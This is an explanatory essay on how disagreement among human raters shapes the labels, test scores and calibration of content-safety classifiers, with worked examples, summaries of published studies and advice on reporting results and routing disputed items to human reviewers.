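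A team that wants to estimate the share of people who would flag an item could adapt the SafeAtlas-VL method. The team would ask perhaps 20 people to judge each of several hundred items, then calculate the average share who flagged the items for each combination of model votes. If an average of 15% of people flag the items that all three models clear, the soft label for that combination should be 0.15 instead of 0. Items with the same model votes would still get the same label, even if people disagree about one and agree about another, so the team would need to keep asking people about the topics where this happens most.

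## Testing a model against disputed labels

Raters also disagree about the items a team uses to test its model, so the test labels need an aggregation rule too. Changing that rule changes the score even when the model stays the same.

### One classifier, four sets of scores

Suppose three raters judge 1,000 test items, and a classifier flags 126 of them:

| Flags from raters | Items | Flagged by the classifier | Share |
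|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 3 | 40 | 38 | 95% |

The classifier's scores depend on which of these items count as harmful:

| Test rule | Harmful items | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 200 | 55% | 87% | 89% |
| Majority | 100 | 80% | 63% | 93% |
| Unanimity | 40 | 95% | 30% | 91% |
| Agreement filter | 40 | 95% | 70% | 98% |

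A stricter rule for counting items as harmful raises recall because the items it excludes are the ones this classifier most often misses. It also lowers precision because the classifier's flags on those items become false alarms. A company could truthfully advertise 95% recall or 87% precision, but the two figures come from different rules.

The rule can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a second classifier flags 40, 60, 50 and 39 items in the four rows. Its F1 is 0.77 under the any-flag rule, compared with 0.67 for the first classifier. Under the majority rule, the first classifier scores higher, with 0.71 against 0.62.

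Testing only on items where raters agree gives the highest accuracy. The classifier is right on 98% of the 840 undisputed items, but it matches the majority on only 70% of the 160 disputed ones. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) reports a large effect from the same kind of filtering. Its models predicted people's safety preferences about driving with 79–83% accuracy. After the researchers removed test samples on which raters disagreed, the smaller model scored 92.9% and the larger one 100%. They conclude that most of the earlier errors came from ambiguous preferences. That may be right, but the filtered scores leave out situations that a car will still encounter.

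A team that drops items should say how many. *AURA-Eval* reports that it removed four scenarios because the user's request was too ambiguous to label, and that its comparison with human raters excluded 17 items on which its panel of models tied.

### Scores rise with agreement

Leonardelli and colleagues, who found that tweets with 3–2 votes added little to training, also measured how agreement in the test data affects scores. They tested their own classifier, trained on 5–0 and 4–1 tweets, and 81 systems from OffensEval 2020, a public competition in detecting offensive tweets. These are the F1 scores:

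| Votes on the test tweets | Their classifier | Average of 81 competition systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 0.574 | 0.656 |

Most competition entries had scored above 0.90. When the researchers had five raters judge 1,173 of the competition's test tweets, the raters were unanimous on 76% of them and split 3–2 on only 10%. Weighting the systems' average scores at the three levels of agreement by these shares gives about 0.88. With equal numbers of tweets at each level, the same systems would have averaged about 0.80. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore want test sets to include more disputed items. Tests of reward models have the same problem with comparisons that split raters.

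Part of the drop comes from the test labels. If flag shares are spread evenly, about a third of 3–2 votes differ from the population's majority. After correcting the first column's scores for such errors and treating F1 as accuracy, which is roughly fair for balanced data, we estimate that the classifier matched the population's majority on about 87%, 84% and 74% of tweets at the three levels of agreement. On this estimate, the classifier still does worse on disputed tweets, but by 13 points instead of 29.

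### When the test repeats the training rule

Teams usually set aside part of their labelled data for testing, so the same rule for combining raters' labels produces both the training and test labels. A high score then shows that the classifier imitates the rule well, but not that the rule was right.

If most raters judged the user instead of the chatbot, as some did in DICES, the majority labels would contain the same mistake in both the training and test data. A classifier that had learned the mistake would then score higher than one that correctly judged only the reply.

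Comparisons between rules are circular for the same reason. Classifiers trained on any-flag and majority labels have different boundaries, and each will do better on a test that uses its own rule, so their scores are not evidence of which boundary the product needs.

*SynthAVE*, the study of product data, reports a circular score. Where its panel of models agreed with the original machine-made label, that label also served as the reference. A unanimous panel that matched the label therefore scored 100% by definition, as the study acknowledges. A second expert then judged 400 items without seeing the panel's vote and overturned five of the panel's labels, none of them among the 100 unanimous ones. This review does measure the panel's accuracy, although finding no errors in 100 items is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

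One precaution is to test a model against raters whose votes were left out of training. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on the votes of 80 out of 100 raters and compared the predictions with the votes of the other 20, using different items for training and testing. This checks whether a model has learned more than the habits of one panel. But raters from the same pool who follow the same instructions can share a misreading, which this test wouldn't detect.

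Labels from a different source are a stronger check. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used one set of labels to correct the outputs of safety classifiers, then scored the corrected outputs against separate human labels without any retraining or threshold changes. The two sets of labels agreed on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other, so a classifier that copied the first set perfectly would get those scores against the human labels. A safety team could ask policy experts to label a few hundred items without seeing the raters' votes, then use the experts' labels to compare classifiers trained under different rules.

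### Scoring a model against individual people

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed testing a model against each rater's opinion instead of one combined label. (Several of them later developed jury learning.) They wanted to count stable opinions, meaning the answer a rater would give most often if asked about the same item many times, and to leave out slips. Their method has four steps:

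1. **Estimate how often raters slip.** If a rater departs from their stable opinion with probability *e*, two of their answers to the same question differ with probability r = 2e(1 − e). Solving for *e* gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. **Correct the votes.** Slips make people look more divided than they are. For two classes, the corrected share is (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e), with negative results set to zero.
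3. **Draw new test labels.** For each item, draw at least ten labels at random from the corrected shares.
4. **Score the model.** Compare its single prediction for the item with every one of those labels.

The researchers applied this to a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. It includes 100,696 judgements from raters who saw a comment more than once. For comments that about 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *e* is 17.6%. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 65%. (The paper prints 54%, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

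They then tested a popular model from a Jigsaw competition, along with an "oracle" that always predicts the majority label:

| | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, combined labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Model, individual opinions | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle, individual opinions | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The model is long out of date, but the drop in recall is still instructive. When one person finds a comment toxic and most others don't, a combined label leaves out that person's opinion. In the new test, the comment counts as missed harm if the model doesn't flag it.

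Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy, but not of the measures in the table. The real model's recall is slightly higher than the oracle's, and any model can raise its recall by flagging more items.

AUROC is a bigger problem, because it measures how well a model ranks items, and the oracle answers only yes or no. In the 1,000-item example, a majority oracle has an AUROC of 0.84 against the individual votes. A model that ranked the items by number of flags would reach 0.98. The paper's abstract reports a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but the first figure is the AUROC claimed for real models and the second is that of the yes-or-no oracle. The change from 0.973 to 0.726 for one model is a fairer comparison.

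Disagreement limits accuracy more on some tasks than on others. The oracle matched 99.7% of individual opinions about which sense of a word a sentence used, and 91.1% about the photographs in CIFAR-10H. It matched only 79.5% about adult content on web pages and 62.6% about the credibility of news articles.

These limits depend on how the team estimates slips. A second method, which predicts each rater's answers from those of similar raters, raised the oracle's recall on the Jigsaw data from 0.494 to 0.623. Gordon and colleagues sensibly advise choosing the method in advance where anyone might be tempted to inflate the score. They also tested the correction on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, where it closed 27% of the gap between the oracle's measured accuracy and the figure based on those raters' most frequent answers.

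### What to report

A team should keep every rater's vote with an anonymous rater ID, and publish the votes if privacy allows. It should also state its full rule for combining votes, including how it handled ties, missing votes and dropped items. Readers who prefer another rule can then apply it themselves.

Even if the votes must stay private, the team can report its results by level of agreement. The first table in the 1,000-item example has only four rows, and anyone can use it to calculate recall and precision under every rule in the second table.

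The next figure to report is the best score possible with a single prediction per item. In the example, that score is 94.7%, reached by always predicting the majority label. The classifier agrees with 2,738 of the 3,000 individual votes, or 91.3%, and clearing every item would agree with 88.7%. The classifier therefore covers a bit less than half the distance between a filter that clears everything and the best possible one. A reader would not guess this from its 98% accuracy on undisputed items or its 93% accuracy under the majority rule.

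With only three raters, the estimated limit of 94.7% is too high. If an item divides the population evenly, the majority of three raters matches 75% of those raters' votes on average, but only 50% of new raters' votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) analyses a similar bias for emotion labels. In the example, the true limit must be between about 91% and 95%, so three raters are too few to show how much the classifier could still improve.

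Having many raters on a small part of the test set helps. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared language models with 112 DICES raters by correlating each set of ratings with the share of all the raters who called a conversation unsafe. The correlation was 0.51 for the median rater, 0.61 for GPT-4, and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95.

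The target was reliable enough for the researchers to look for patterns in GPT-4's disagreements with the majority. GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user asked for advice, such as medical or legal advice, and the chatbot gave an innocuous reply. This looks like a difference in policy between GPT-4 and the raters, and a team can decide which it agrees with. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same comparison would work for a current one.

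The usual calibration test checks whether a model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, counting the majority label as right. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes no sense when people disagree about the answer. Suppose 60% of people would flag each of 100 items as harmful. With enough raters, the majority label is "harmful" for all 100. A model that gives every item a 0.6 probability of being harmful matches the split in opinion exactly, but by the usual test it is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

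A team can instead group items by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its ratings that were flags. If raters flagged about 45% of the time on items scored around 0.3, those scores are too low. This works even with three raters per item, because chance differences average out across a large group. It can also reveal improvements that don't show up in accuracy. On disputed HateXplain posts, for example, soft labels barely changed accuracy but made the model less overconfident.

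Measures that compare individual items are harder to interpret. The soft Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares of raters who flag each item. If the true share is 0.3, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared difference of 0.07 with three raters, compared with about 0.01 with 20. Scores from datasets with different numbers of raters therefore aren't directly comparable.

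*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that matching raters' proportions isn't calibration, because the share of people who choose an answer isn't the probability that it is correct. This objection is sound when a policy determines the correct answer. A team should check calibration against the share of raters who flagged an item only if it wants the score to predict what people would say. If it wants the probability of a policy violation, it should check against expert labels.

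### Sending likely disputes to a person

A model can also predict which new items people would disagree about, so that a person can review them. The simplest way is to train on soft labels and send items with middling scores to reviewers. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains a toxicity classifier to predict disagreement as a second task, and lets moderators choose how much predicted disagreement triggers a review. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) compares a classifier's output with an estimate of how raters would divide, and gives no answer when the two differ too much.

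In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether language models' written justifications can improve such predictions. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano five sets of instructions, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and law. With each set, the model decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. Software then measured how similar the five justifications were.

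The test used 1,000 items from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps each rater's judgements. Human disagreement is the spread of those judgements on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Decisions | Justifications | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four of five agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Three against two | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
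| Three against two | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

The aim was to find the quarter of items on which people disagreed most. Using both decisions and justifications gave an AUROC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.66 and 0.50 using only the vote split. A classifier trained on 200 items with known human disagreement did about as well as the new method, with 0.73 and 0.56. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.72 is roughly 0.68 to 0.76, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

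Reviewing only the splits with similar justifications leaves people fewer comments to check. The five versions split three to two on 762 comments, three quarters of the total, but only 127 of those splits had similar justifications. With an F1 of 0.59, about 111 of the 127 would be among the 250 most disputed comments, and the other 139 most disputed comments would go unreviewed.

Wawer and Chudziak suggest that similar reasoning with different conclusions may be a sign of conflicting values. In one such case, a commenter accused unnamed people of losing touch with reality and destroying what "we" had built. The versions that emphasised harm and community norms would have removed the comment, while those that emphasised free expression and law would have kept it. The researchers concede that missing context could also explain the split, since nobody can tell who "these people" are.

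The paper proposes automating decisions when both the conclusions and the justifications agree, but people disagreed more about those items than about the ones where only the conclusions agreed. This doesn't fit the paper's theory well, though there were only 41 such items and the result may not hold up in a larger sample. The different instructions seem to matter, because when all five versions had the same instructions, F1 fell to 0.50 and the method no longer did better than simply measuring how much the justifications differed.

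The study didn't involve professional moderators or test whether review led to better decisions. The 1,000-item example gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose a system finds 44% of the 160 disputed items, and 88% of the items it sends to reviewers are disputed. It sends about 81 items, and the classifier's accuracy under the majority rule is about 95.2% on the rest, up from 93.4% on all 1,000. This is still well below its 98% accuracy on undisputed items, because more than half of the disputed items are still classified automatically.

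Predicted disagreement is also an incomplete guide to which items need review. Ranking items by it could put a mild insult that raters disagree about ahead of bomb-making instructions that the classifier narrowly cleared. A team should also consider how much damage a wrong decision would do, and have reviewers check a random sample of the items the system didn't send them.
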